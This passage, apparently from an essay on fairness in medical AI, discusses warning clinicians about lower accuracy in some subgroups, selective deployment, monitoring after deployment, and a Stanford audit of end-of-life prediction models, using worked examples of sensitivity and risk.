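A hospital can use the tool for everyone and tell doctors which patients it works less well for. Suppose 10 per cent of the patients in each group have cancer, and the tool wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy patients. If it finds 90 per cent of cancers in group J, an unflagged patient in that group still has a 1.2 per cent risk of having cancer. If it finds 68 per cent in group K, an unflagged patient there has a 3.8 per cent risk, about three times as high. A doctor who knows this can ask patients in group K to come back sooner or refer more of them for a biopsy.

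The doctor has to see the warning with the result, because a table in the documentation will probably have no effect. The warning should also include instructions, because a vague statement that the tool is "less accurate" in group K might lead doctors to ignore its flags there too. That would be a serious error, because with these numbers a flag in group K is right 43 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than in group J (50 per cent).

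### Selective deployment

If a tool would harm one group, a hospital could use it only for the others. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) defend this in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, using breast cancer and melanoma as examples. They argue that delaying a tool until it works for everyone would cause avoidable deaths among patients it already works for, while using it for everyone would harm patients underrepresented in the training data. Selective deployment avoids both harms. They accept it only when including the underrepresented patients would harm them, so their argument would not justify it for the version of the skin tool that finds 68 cancers in group K.

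Their proposal requires hospitals to be open with the excluded patients about what the tool cannot do and to offer them additional services. It also requires developers to urgently collect the missing data. Where necessary, governments should regulate and pay for this, to keep the exclusion as short as possible.

The most serious objection to selective deployment is that the excluded patients will often belong to groups whose data are missing because medicine has neglected them. Everyone else would then get the benefits of new technology first. Vandersluis and Savulescu take this history seriously but think the extra services and new data are better remedies than a tool that harms the same patients again. They seem right about patients who need a diagnosis today, since an inaccurate tool does nothing to compensate them for past neglect.

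The exclusion might not be temporary, because once a developer can sell a tool for most patients, it has less commercial reason to pay for data on the rest. A purchaser could counter this by agreeing to renew the contract only if the developer makes progress by a fixed date. The hospital can also run the tool on excluded patients without showing doctors the scores, then compare the scores with later diagnoses. This provides evidence about the excluded group without exposing anyone to the tool's mistakes.

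Race is also a poor way to decide whom to exclude. A skin tool may fail because the patient has dark skin, and skin tone varies widely within every racial group, or because the camera takes poor photographs. A rule based on the actual cause would exclude fewer patients unnecessarily. It would also be easier to defend in the United States, where withholding a tool from patients because of their race would be intentional differential treatment, even if the motive were to protect them. Restrictions by age are more familiar, as when regulators approve a device only for adults because nobody has tested it on children.

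### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital can also start using a tool while its developer is still improving it, as long as someone checks the results. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, recommend auditing tools by patient group before deployment and monitoring them continuously afterwards. Their best example is QRISK, a family of British models that predict cardiovascular disease. Earlier tools, based on the American Framingham study, were unevenly calibrated across white, South Asian and Black British patients. QRISK's developers added ethnicity, deprivation and other illnesses as inputs, and checked calibration by group in successive versions. Zhao and colleagues see the repeated revisions as evidence that such models still need constant checking, because patients and record-keeping differ from those in the original data.

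Monitoring can make a gap look smaller than it is, because a hospital learns about a missed cancer only if someone later diagnoses it. Suppose the skin tool finds 68 of 100 cancers in group K, and only half of the 32 patients it misses later return to the hospital and get a diagnosis. The hospital will count 68 cancers found and 16 missed, and calculate a sensitivity of 81 per cent. If all the missed patients in group J return and get a diagnosis, the hospital will correctly measure the tool's sensitivity for that group as 90 per cent, and the gap between the groups will appear to be 9 points instead of 22. Groups with poor access to care are the most likely to be affected. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients would give a better estimate.

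Successful treatment also makes a model's accuracy harder to measure. If doctors give a preventive drug to everyone a model flags, fewer of those patients will have a heart attack, and the model will seem to have overestimated their risk. Its scores will seem more accurate for a group that gets less treatment after a flag. Collecting enough data on small groups may also take years, especially for groups defined by several characteristics at once. A hospital should therefore decide, before it starts using the tool, what result would make it restrict or withdraw it. A sensible minimum is the performance of existing care in each group.

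An audit at Stanford, *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022), examined two models that identify patients who may be near the end of life, so that doctors can discuss their wishes with them. One came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, and Stanford had developed the other. On the general medical wards, Stanford's model had a sensitivity of 69 per cent and Epic's 20 per cent. The audit found no differences by sex, but both models had lower sensitivity for Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "Other". A comparison by sex alone would have missed this gap, and switching models would not have removed it.

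The auditors had no record of who was near death, so they asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a certain time. If clinicians misjudged one group, the audit could not have detected it. Even so, all ten clinicians surveyed afterwards said that results by group would affect their decision to use a model. Auditing the two models took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months. The most common obstacles were poor demographic records and lack of access to data.
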